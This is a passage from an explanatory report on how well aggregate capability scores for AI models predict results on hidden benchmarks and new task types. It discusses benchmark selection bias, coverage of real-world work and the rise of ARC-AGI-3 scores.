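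Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because two predicted hidden scores most accurately. They also examined blocks of the table with no missing scores, ranging from 4 benchmarks and 42 models to 13 benchmarks and 6 models. Two factors explained over 90% of the variance in every block. This is less impressive for the smallest blocks, because five factors always explain all the variance among six models.

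Other tables seem to need more factors. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, pooled nine leaderboards into a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks and needed eight components to explain 90% of the variance. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation*, also arrived at eight, for 157 models and 86 tasks. Two factors can still predict best in a table that is three-quarters empty, even if models really differ in more ways, because every extra factor adds weights that the program must estimate.

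The first factor is general strength, and all 133 benchmarks have a positive weight on it. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search. Four of the five models that score highest on this second factor are Claude models. This is similar to the result of Burnham's analysis of Epoch's data, though the benchmarks divide differently.

### How large the errors are

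Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the error in several ways. The figures are medians, in percentage points for nearly all benchmarks:

| What the program could see | Median error |
|---|---|
| A random half of each model's scores | 4.6 |
| Five benchmarks chosen for accuracy | 3.93 |
| Five benchmarks chosen from a cheaper list | 4.55 |
| One score from a newly released model | 9.20 |
| Five scores from a newly released model | 4.83 |
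| Ten scores from a newly released model | 2.57 |

For comparison, predicting the benchmark's average score for every model is off by about 10 points. Predicting from only a model's average standing on its other benchmarks, much as an aggregate capability score would, is off by about 8. The second method assumes that all benchmarks respond equally to general strength, so a properly fitted single factor should do better. Still, much of the improvement from 10 points to 4.6 comes from information that a plain average discards.

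An error of 4.6 points is also not far above the noise in the scores. Running the same model twice can change a result by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5.

The most realistic test uses newly released models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each one, they trained the program only on models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the rest. With one score, the program did little better than guessing the average, but revealing five nearly halved the error.

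The figure for ten scores understates the prediction error, because the revealed scores count as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 results, so with ten revealed, ten of its errors are zero by definition and its median error, 0.5 points, is the smallest of the other eleven. This matters least for the three models with the most results, which had median errors of 4.2 to 5.7 points. The same rule slightly lowers the 3.93 figure for the five chosen benchmarks. Those five (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) also came from a search for the set that worked best on this same table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the figure isn't an estimate for new data.

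Some errors are much larger than the median. A range must be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. For a prediction of 50%, that range is roughly 36% to 64%, which is narrow enough to tell a weak model from a strong one but often too wide to tell whether a model will pass a threshold.

The program was better at predicting rankings. The completed table put 92.1% of pairs in the right order when the two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, and 83.8% of all pairs, including near-ties. The program was less good at identifying the leaders, as range restriction would suggest, and found 72.4% of the models that belonged in the top tenth on a typical benchmark.

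The results hold up on other data. An August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, gave a median error of 4.4 points. On a table built from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the error was 2.9 points, although simply predicting each benchmark's median score gave an error of only 4.1.

### When not to trust a prediction

To see why some predictions fail, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark that correlates most strongly with each benchmark. This strongest correlation was typically 0.97. It was weakest for a suite of safety tests (0.62), followed by MRCR v1, which tests finding items in long texts (0.68), and HealthBench, which covers medical conversations (−0.79). Next came a test of reading documents and a test of making complicated calls to other software. None of the five is a conventional exam in mathematics, science or programming.

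The 0.97 should be discounted somewhat because, as in Epoch's data, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Two unrelated benchmarks compared on five models would correlate beyond ±0.97 about once in 160 tries, and each benchmark has up to 132 possible neighbours. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of a test of professional work and a test of broad web searches, which correlate at 0.99 on five leading models. They say this doesn't mean one predicts the other.

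Deleting three-quarters of the other models' scores on the target benchmark significantly reduced accuracy, as did hiding all benchmarks that correlated with it at 0.85 or more. Predictions were more accurate when the model had many known scores and a close peer in the table, and when the training data included recent releases. A second program was trained to estimate which predictions were safe, and the fifth it rated safest had a median error of 1.8 points. A forecaster can therefore identify some good predictions in advance, but only by checking for the kind of evidence that a new task lacks.

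Smola's results show that predictions can be very poor when there is little data. Smola chose five benchmarks, used them to predict held-out models' scores on all the others, and measured R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for. An R² of 0 means that the predictions are no better than the benchmark averages. When the five were chosen by Smola's recommended method, R² was 0.92 on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, where every model had taken every subject, 0.61 on the pooled leaderboards, and 0.05 on a smaller version of the BenchPress table.

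This result is compatible with the median error of 4.6 points. Smola's method uses at most five scores per model, while BenchPress uses all the known ones. R² also squares the errors, so a few large ones can lower it sharply without changing the median. It is more worrying that the method's expected accuracy can be far too high. For one way of choosing benchmarks, the correlations estimated from this table implied an R² of 0.76, but the actual R² was −0.09. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks for the correlations to be reliable, and the correlations alone didn't reveal this.

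### How well the Epoch index fits each benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, so its fit is more direct evidence of what an aggregate score can do. Ho and colleagues compared the actual scores on each benchmark with those their formula predicts. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes were estimated from these same scores, so the figures show how well one number summarises known results, not how well it predicts unknown ones. Even so, on the benchmarks with more than 25 scores, an average of 29% of the variation between models remains unexplained.

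Ho and colleagues also ran a cross-validation, in which they split the scores into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. R² was 0.86, higher than the 0.71 and 0.81 for known scores, but the figures measure different things. The 0.86 covers all benchmarks together, so it includes the formula's success in predicting that models do well on school arithmetic and badly on research mathematics. The 0.71 and 0.81 count only differences between models on the same benchmark.

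In the cross-validation, the mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. If Ho and colleagues calculated their other measure of fit (the Akaike information criterion) in the usual way, the typical miss on scores used in the fitting was about 7 points. Hiding a score thus makes the prediction noticeably worse but far from useless. The 10-point figure isn't directly comparable to BenchPress's 4.6, because squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight.

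Ho and colleagues also dropped random sets of benchmarks a hundred times and estimated everything again each time. The models' estimated yearly progress hardly changed, from 0.55 units to a median of 0.54. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. They didn't predict the scores on the dropped benchmarks.

### Predicting models stronger than any seen before

Most of these tests predict missing scores among models of similar strength. People who use capability scores to forecast usually want to know how a model better than all earlier ones will perform, which requires extrapolation.

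*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), an early and influential study, fitted scaling laws to 77 existing open models from 21 families. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, and fitting one requires training a series of models. Three principal components explained about 97% of the variance in the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Ruan and colleagues concluded that families share the same few abilities but differ in how efficiently they turn computation into them.

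They then related these components to performance on harder tasks with an S-curve like the one in the Epoch formula. They fitted the curve to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, with programming ability as the main factor. They also published their fitted curves so that others could check them against future models.

This forecast extrapolated to stronger models but not to an unknown task, because weaker models had already attempted the agent tasks and their results determined the curve. Kearns's forecasts for left-out subtasks had the same advantage. The 2024 tables were also nearly complete. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied the method to their own table, which had many more gaps, its median error was at best 5.9 points. They still consider the method better suited than BenchPress to predicting a strong model's performance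 from weaker models alone.

Results are more discouraging for extrapolation within a single benchmark. Some evaluators save money by giving a new model only a few of a benchmark's questions and estimating its full score from those. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. Each method could use all the answers from some models, but at most 50 answers from each model whose score it estimated.

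The simplest method picks 50 questions at random and reports the share that the model gets right. For a model with a true score of 70%, the standard error of that estimate is about 6.5 points. When old and new models came from the same mix, a regression cut the average error by 37%. It learned from the old models how answers to the 50 questions relate to the full score.

Zhang and colleagues then had the methods estimate the performance of the best models after learning only from weaker ones. Most of the methods no longer beat the simple average. One exception, which uses other models' answers but corrects them with the new model's own, stayed ahead by a modest margin. The others probably lost their advantage because weak models fail particular questions for particular reasons, and a regression learns those patterns. The patterns don't hold for a stronger model that no longer fails in the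 same way. The simple average avoids this problem because it uses no information about other models.

This experiment is about questions within a benchmark, so it doesn't show that a general score fails to predict other benchmarks. But learned relations between results can break down in the same way whether the results are for single questions or whole benchmarks. Smola found that models from the same family are usually harder to predict when the data include none of them, and BenchPress needed recent models in its training data. Both findings suggest that such predictions depend on having data from similar models.

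### Hidden cells and hidden task types

In every BenchPress test, the program had other models' scores on the benchmark it was predicting. The tests therefore measure how well it predicts a new model's score on an established benchmark, not how well it predicts performance on a new kind of task.

In the earlier example, suppose that no model has taken the web-search benchmark, so its average and both weights are unknown. If the second weight is −6 instead of 6, the new model's predicted score is 30 instead of 54. If the second weight is 6 but the average is 60 instead of 30, the prediction is 84. The mathematics and coding results fit all of these possibilities equally well, and adding more models or more mathematics benchmarks would not rule any of them out. Matrix completion can fill gaps in a column only if the column contains some scores. In the test with newly released models, Zeng and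 Papailiopoulos dropped cells for which the program could produce no prediction, presumably including those for any benchmark that no earlier model had taken.

A formal result by Karuturi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They prove that a benchmark suite with fewer tasks than there are underlying factors can't give any useful guarantee about unseen tasks. With enough tasks, they can calculate a range for a model's score on an unseen one. But they assume that all tasks, seen and unseen, draw on the same few factors, and the views described earlier disagree about whether that is true.

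A few experiments come closer to hiding a whole benchmark or category:

| Test | What was hidden | What remained known |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, category test | All other benchmarks in the target's category | Some models' scores on the target |
| Smola, group test | A group of benchmarks, while choosing which to run | Earlier models' scores on that group |
| Zhou and colleagues, left-out benchmarks | All results on the target benchmark | The wording of its questions |

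In the category test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on a benchmark without using any other benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics. Accuracy did not change significantly across 43 benchmarks. This is some support for a general ability, because coding and science results evidently replaced the missing mathematics results. The support would be stronger if the data had not included other models' scores on the target benchmark.

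Smola chose which benchmarks to run while ignoring one group, such as one type of task in a collection for text-embedding models, and then used the chosen benchmarks to predict scores on that group. They predicted those scores no better than randomly chosen benchmarks did. This means that benchmarks picked to represent one set of tasks won't necessarily represent another set better than random ones. The result isn't a failure of prediction, because random choices can work quite well.

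Only Zhou and colleagues, using the demand ratings described earlier, forecast performance on a target benchmark without using any model's results on it. Their target benchmarks still consisted of written questions.

A side experiment suggests that a description of a task might help in predicting scores on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were removed, about the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 points when they were included. Some of the improvement may come from knowing what each benchmark involves, which could carry over to a new task. But GPT-5.5 may just have remembered published scores, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

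Scores from a few models can help predict how other models will do on the same benchmark. For each of 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid all but five models' scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 5.8 points, compared with 4.7 when they revealed twenty scores. The 80% range was still wide, at 32 points with five scores and 23 with twenty. Someone who can run a new task on five varied models can therefore predict other models' scores nearly as well as on an ordinary benchmark, provided that the task behaves like these 23 benchmarks and the five models don't all fail it.

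Even without trial results, the table supports a guess about how models will rank on a new task. Counting only measured scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with the general factor. If a new task came from the same population as these benchmarks, a forecaster could be fairly sure that stronger models would tend to do better on it. But developers and leaderboard operators chose that population. The table leaves out another 171 benchmarks in the collection that had too few results, as well as all tasks that nobody has made into a benchmark.

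## How benchmarks are selected from the space of possible tasks

Testing a score on held-out benchmarks measures how well it predicts other benchmarks. The result carries over to a new task only if that task resembles a random draw from the same source as the benchmarks. If the 133 benchmarks in the BenchPress table were a random sample of all tasks, a forecaster could be 95% confident that at most one task in twenty correlates negatively with the general factor, because only two of the benchmarks do. But people did not pick those benchmarks at random, so the calculation gives no information about tasks they would never have picked. Adding more benchmarks chosen in the same way would shrink the margin of error but would not correct the selection bias.

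Selection is a problem for forecasters only when the tasks that become benchmarks differ from other tasks in ways that matter to the forecast. Suppose that tasks with checkable answers have a loading of 0.9 on the general factor and all other tasks have a loading of 0.4. If 90% of benchmarks but only half of real tasks are checkable, the average loading is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 for benchmarks and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 for real tasks.

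| | Checkable | Average loading | Chance that the higher-scoring of two random models does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 90% | 0.85 | 83% |
| Real tasks | 50% | 0.65 | 74% |

The last column uses the formula given earlier for pairs of job applicants. Someone who validated the score on benchmarks would expect 83% but get 74%, or only 63% for a task known to be uncheckable.

A forecaster who knew which benchmarks were checkable could estimate the two loadings separately and give each a weight of one half. But in a collection of 40 benchmarks, only four would be uncheckable, and those four would have to represent half of all tasks. With no uncheckable benchmarks, reweighting would be impossible.

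### Samples of convenience

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, published before chatbots became popular, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that benchmarks of supposedly general ability are falsely presented as covering everything, and that their designers chose the tasks largely for convenience. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum said to contain everything in the world and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

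GLUE is a set of language tests on which Ilić found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance. Its designers informally asked colleagues for proposals and received 30. They rejected many because of licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for models to improve. The remaining tasks all involve classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences, so Ilić's result covers only a narrow range of tasks.

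A sample can be informative without containing everything, so Raji and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, however much its designers add to it. A poll of a thousand voters can forecast a national election. But pollsters try to choose voters at random, and the designers of these benchmarks didn't try to choose tasks that way.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. At least some of the material in 38.2% came from exams or other existing sources.

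Existing material is easy to reuse, but it was written for other purposes. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results don't predict how it will do with larger numbers. Old exam questions are also more likely to appear in training data. Both effects make forecasts too optimistic.

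### Checkable, short and self-contained

Designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer counts as correct only if it is identical to the stored one. Only 13.0% used human ratings. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, includes only questions with unambiguous answers that are easy to verify.

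Automatic grading also affects which part of a task counts. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, accepts a repair if it passes the project's automated tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project adopts) to review 296 AI-written repairs. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for inconsistency among maintainers, who accepted only 68% of human repairs that the projects had adopted. After the adjustment, the models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

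The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they can't produce acceptable work. Still, the result shows that a forecast based on the automatic score would be too high for someone who needs finished repairs. The score may also rank the models inaccurately, since GPT-5's code was much lower in quality than code from Anthropic's models.

In a smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests on 38% of 18 software tasks, but none of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed was ready to use. To compare test results with manual review, METR had to choose tasks that came with good tests, as automatically graded benchmarks do, and it warns that these tasks may be more clearly specified than most.

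Benchmark tasks also have to make sense on their own. Repairs to real software often come out of long discussions between contributors, and OpenAI points out that the resulting descriptions, code and tests don't always form clean, isolated tasks. METR's tasks are cleaner. None involve other agents and few require careful use of a limited resource, according to METR's own list of differences from real work, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR thinks having to coordinate or compete with others would probably make tasks harder. If so, these omissions make models look better than they would in most offices.

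The need to keep tests short and cheap can make benchmarks understate what models can do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single experiment in which agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Repeating that for hundreds of tasks would be too expensive. Benchmarks therefore tend to give models small budgets, and may count a failure when an agent meets an obstacle that a person could clear in seconds, such as a test to prove that the user is human.

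Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to create an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a simple breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, but four of these were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' approval step or a software crash. Without help, the agent would have failed for reasons that had little to do with its ability. This was a single run, so it shows that success is possible but not how often it happens.

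### Neither perfect nor hopeless

A benchmark can't distinguish between models if they all pass it or all fail it. *Humanity's Last Exam* was designed to be harder because models were scoring over 90% on popular tests. One of the main creators of METR's time-horizon measure writes in a note on its limits (METR, 2026) that most benchmark developers, including METR, mostly make tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in a year or two. He acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias.

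*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes choosing tasks deliberately to save money. Testing one agent on the 50 software repairs in its data cost a median of $163. The paper suggests running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Reductions of this kind mostly preserve rankings. When the agents used scaffolds absent from the earlier data, the best selection method still ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. Predictions of the actual scores got much worse, with R² falling from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.65.

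How the filter affects a forecast of a model's success rate depends on which tasks it removes. Suppose a model always succeeds at 80% of the tasks in some job, succeeds half the time at another 10%, and always fails at the rest. Its true success rate is 85%, but it would score 50% on a benchmark made only from the middle group. If the model instead always failed at 80% of the tasks and always succeeded at 10%, its true rate would be 15%, but it would still score 50% on the benchmark. The filter therefore understates the success rate of a model that can do most of the job and overstates that of a model that fails at most of it.

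The way benchmarks are selected makes capability scores look more useful for ranking models. Benchmarks contain an unusually large share of tasks on which current models differ. A new task may be one that all of them complete or all of them fail, so there would be no difference in performance for the score to predict.

Some designers look for failures on easy tasks instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures how reliably the leading models complete elementary tasks, and its examples include tasks that people find straightforward but models from several developers fail. A benchmark that keeps mainly the easy tasks that models fail will understate how well models do easy tasks in general.

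### What people publish and what developers train for

Publication adds further biases. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) argues that academics design benchmarks for impact, measured in citations and use, while companies want to show that their latest product is the best. An academic may therefore favour a test with surprising failures, while a company has reason to report the tests on which its model does well.

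The companies' choices also weaken the evidence from left-out scores. Many scores in the BenchPress table come from developers' announcements. Hiding and predicting one of these scores tests the method on a result that a developer chose to publish, and the unpublished results may have been worse. Epoch AI accepts that developers may select flattering results, and tries to limit the problem by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too.

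Once a benchmark is published, developers can train on similar tasks, as Karpathy described. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. The METR researcher concludes that people in his job would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies use for training to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance.

A benchmark may represent its field fairly when it appears but no longer do so a year later, because developers have trained their models for it. Forecasts based on its scores will then be too high unless that training improves performance on related tasks equally. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, open-weight models are further behind than their scores suggest.

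Several of these filters appear in Epoch's criteria for its index. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". "Unsaturated" excludes tests that the best models have nearly mastered, and wide use gives developers a reason to train for a test. Scores must also lie between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out WebDev Arena, which rates models through head-to-head contests. Requiring diversity and economic value counteracts this narrowing, as does adding older benchmarks. The criteria suit an index that compares models over many years, but they don't produce a representative sample of tasks.

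### How much of working life the benchmarks cover

To measure how unrepresentative benchmarks are, researchers need a list of tasks compiled for another purpose. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses O*NET, a US government database of what people do in 1,016 occupations. The paper groups this work by field (23 job families, such as legal work) and by activity (41 kinds, such as getting information).

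Wang and colleagues collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of the tasks. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and picked every field and activity that matched. They checked 90 of the results by hand and found about 90% agreement between the model and two human annotators.

The benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). One matching task was enough to count as coverage, so these figures are generous. But the lists include physical work, which software agents can't be expected to do.

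The distribution of tasks is more revealing. Most are in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Other fields that involve a lot of computer work receive very little attention:

| Field | Work that is digital | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks mostly test getting information and working with computers, and largely neglect dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to researchers favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. Management and legal work often have ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to find out whether a decision was right.

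Leaving a field out of benchmarks makes forecasts too optimistic only if models do worse in that field, and the study has limited evidence on whether they do. In existing benchmark runs, agents did best at self-contained thinking and at producing work, and struggled to coordinate with others. This suggests that forecasts are too optimistic for jobs with many meetings and negotiations. But agents also struggled to find information, which the benchmarks cover heavily, so models aren't always weakest at the activities benchmarks neglect.

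A task can also come from the right field but represent it poorly. Of the tasks that Wang and colleagues examined, 27.0% required only one activity, whereas real jobs routinely combine several. Their study covers only agent benchmarks, but the Epoch index includes many tests made up of questions and puzzles, which are probably even less representative of paid work.

### Whether anyone can define "all tasks"

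O*NET makes the comparison possible because it is a finite list. Without such a list, "a random task" has no definite meaning. Someone could count programming as one task, as a hundred (one for each language) or as millions (one for each program), and each count would give programming a different share of all tasks. Ho and colleagues' index has the same problem on a small scale, because splitting a benchmark in half roughly doubles its weight.

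A METR researcher acknowledges that the set of tasks behind the time horizon isn't well defined. A three-year time horizon could mean that a model can replace a person who gets ordinary feedback from a manager during a three-year project, or only that it can do the whole project alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person.

A mathematical argument seems to rule out general ability. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three objects, which makes eight possible rules. Someone who has seen the values for two objects has to predict the third. Two rules fit what they have seen, and one assigns 0 to the third object while the other assigns 1. If all eight rules are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, in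 the 1990s, some of them with William Macready.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over every possible rule linking inputs to outputs, no model is better than any other and no capability score predicts anything. This result depends on giving each rule equal weight. Nearly all of those rules are patternless, like a long list of coin tosses, and nobody pays for such work, so equal weighting poorly describes the tasks people actually face. The theorems therefore don't imply that a score will fail to predict performance on the next real task.

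They do imply that an ability can be general only across tasks that share some structure. Benchmark scores alone can't show that a new task has this structure. Showing this requires either an argument about what the task consists of, as Spearman offered for human thinking, or a trial on tasks designed to be unlike earlier ones.

### Weighting tasks by importance

People who use forecasts care about some tasks far more than others, so a simple average over all tasks doesn't suit them. Wang and colleagues weight fields by number of workers and by total pay. Such weights can change a forecast substantially. In the example at the start of this section, if uncheckable tasks made up half of all tasks but accounted for 70% of all wages, the average loading would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55 instead of 0.65.

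Weights change an average only if they are correlated with the quantity being averaged. According to the METR researcher, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a task in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, and a model's chance of completing it. Weighting those tasks by price would therefore hardly change a model's average success rate. Weighting by pay may matter more across occupations, where pay is related to the kind of work.

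Wages also reflect what people do today, so weighting tasks by wages leaves out work that becomes worthwhile only when AI makes it cheap. Wages are a poor guide to danger, too, so a safety agency would weight tasks by the harm they could cause. A few tasks, such as an attack on a power grid, might then account for nearly all the weight. In that case a large and varied collection of benchmarks would help little, because errors on different tasks would no longer cancel out. The forecast would depend on how those few tasks relate to the general factor and how difficult they are.

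## How models did on task types that were new when introduced

Epoch AI's Burnham proposed checking whether models' general scores predict their results on an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data. He named two obstacles, hidden training data and the extra attention that failures get. If developers have already trained for a task that looks strange to outsiders, a high correlation is no evidence that ability carries over. And if people mainly hear about tests that the best models fail, the best-known unusual tests will start with every model near zero, leaving almost no ranking to predict. Even where a general score predicts how models rank, it may not predict how high they score.

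### Familiar tasks with altered rules

An early experiment partly avoided the first obstacle. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one rule in each. Models had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The reasoning stays the same, so a model should do about as well as before if it has a general method, and worse if it relies on having seen the usual version. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check whether the model had understood the new rule.

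In 2023, GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most altered versions of familiar tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. Performance on the two versions was correlated, so results on a familiar task helped somewhat to predict relative performance on its altered version, but they overestimated absolute performance. These models are many generations old, and the altered tasks weren't wholly new, since base-9 arithmetic, for example, appears in textbooks.

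### A game without instructions

The best-documented recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made puzzle games, 110 of them private, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered.

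The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid making the games resemble existing video games. Their rule of thumb was that two of their own games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

Models earn points for efficiency as well as for finishing. On each level, the score is

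(human baseline actions / model's actions)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%, although testers stop a run at five times the baseline. Because the ratio is squared, moderate improvements can raise the score sharply. A model that cuts its actions from four times the baseline to one and a half times raises its score from 6% to 44%. Later levels carry more weight.

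Humans can solve 100% of the games in the sense that some people can solve each one on first sight, but most people can't solve all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. The four leading models that ARC Prize tested at the launch in March 2026 scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on a private set of 55 games.

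### Whether the order followed general scores

The table compares results on ARC Prize's standard setup with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 158 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 157 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 156 | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | by July | 161 | about 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 159 | 30.2% |
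| GPT-6 Astra | September | 169 | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 79% |

The index values for the first two models come from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a secondary source. The 158 is for GPT-5.4 Pro, a different version from the one ARC Prize tested. Smol AI, a newsletter, gives the index values for Fable 5 and Opus 5. The Decoder reports the 20% as ARC Prize's round figure for "Fable-class" models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

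The rank correlation across the seven models is 0.82, about what the deep view implies for a wide range of models. With so few models, though, the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 0.97. The correlation also comes entirely from the difference between earlier and later models. The three models tested in March rank in the reverse of their order on the index, and so do the two tested in July.

The March reversal means little. Finishing the first level of a five-level game at human efficiency earns a fifteenth of that game's score, which adds 0.12 points to the overall score in a set of 55 games. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 is therefore worth two or three easy levels. Their index values are also just two points apart, and Epoch's estimates aren't that precise. For example, its 90% range for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

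The July gap on ARC-AGI-3 is too large to dismiss in this way, but whether it is a reversal depends on the choice of aggregate. Opus 5 was below Fable 5 on the Epoch index but first on the Artificial Analysis index, with 61 points, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Someone using the Artificial Analysis index would have expected Opus 5 to lead. In November the ARC-AGI-3 order again matched that index, which has Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

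ARC Prize's *Results* lists 19 entries, from July to November 2026, with scores on both ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive puzzles, and its predecessor ARC-AGI-2, which uses static ones. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker infers the rule that changes one grid into another from a few examples. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.89, higher than the median of 0.73 between Epoch's benchmarks, although the two ARC tests come from the same designers and the models range from small to very strong. This suggests that skill at static puzzles is a good guide to which models will do well at interactive ones.

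### Why the level was so hard to predict

The same 19 entries show how little the older test reveals about the level. Four of them scored between 89% and 93% on ARC-AGI-2:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |

Some of this spread comes from differences in setup, since the ARC-AGI-3 column appears to give each model's best result under any setup.

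The Epoch index does no better. Under its formula, each extra index point should multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor. Opus 5 is three points above Opus 4.6, and its odds on ARC-AGI-3 are 86 times as high, so they more than quadrupled with each point. Fable 5.2 is 15 points above Opus 5, but its odds are only about nine times as high, which is about 16% per point. No single difficulty and slope can fit both steps. Errors in the index can't explain the mismatch, because at 16% per point the first step would have taken about 31 points instead of three. The formula assumes that a score is the share of tasks answered correctly, so it may not suit a score based on squared efficiency. A forecaster who had only the index in March could not have known this.

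Before the launch, the benchmark's designers also wrongly expected that models would still need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published six months after the launch, reports that the best version of GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### What explains the rise

One cause is the scaffold. In July, OpenAI found that the standard scaffold threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products.

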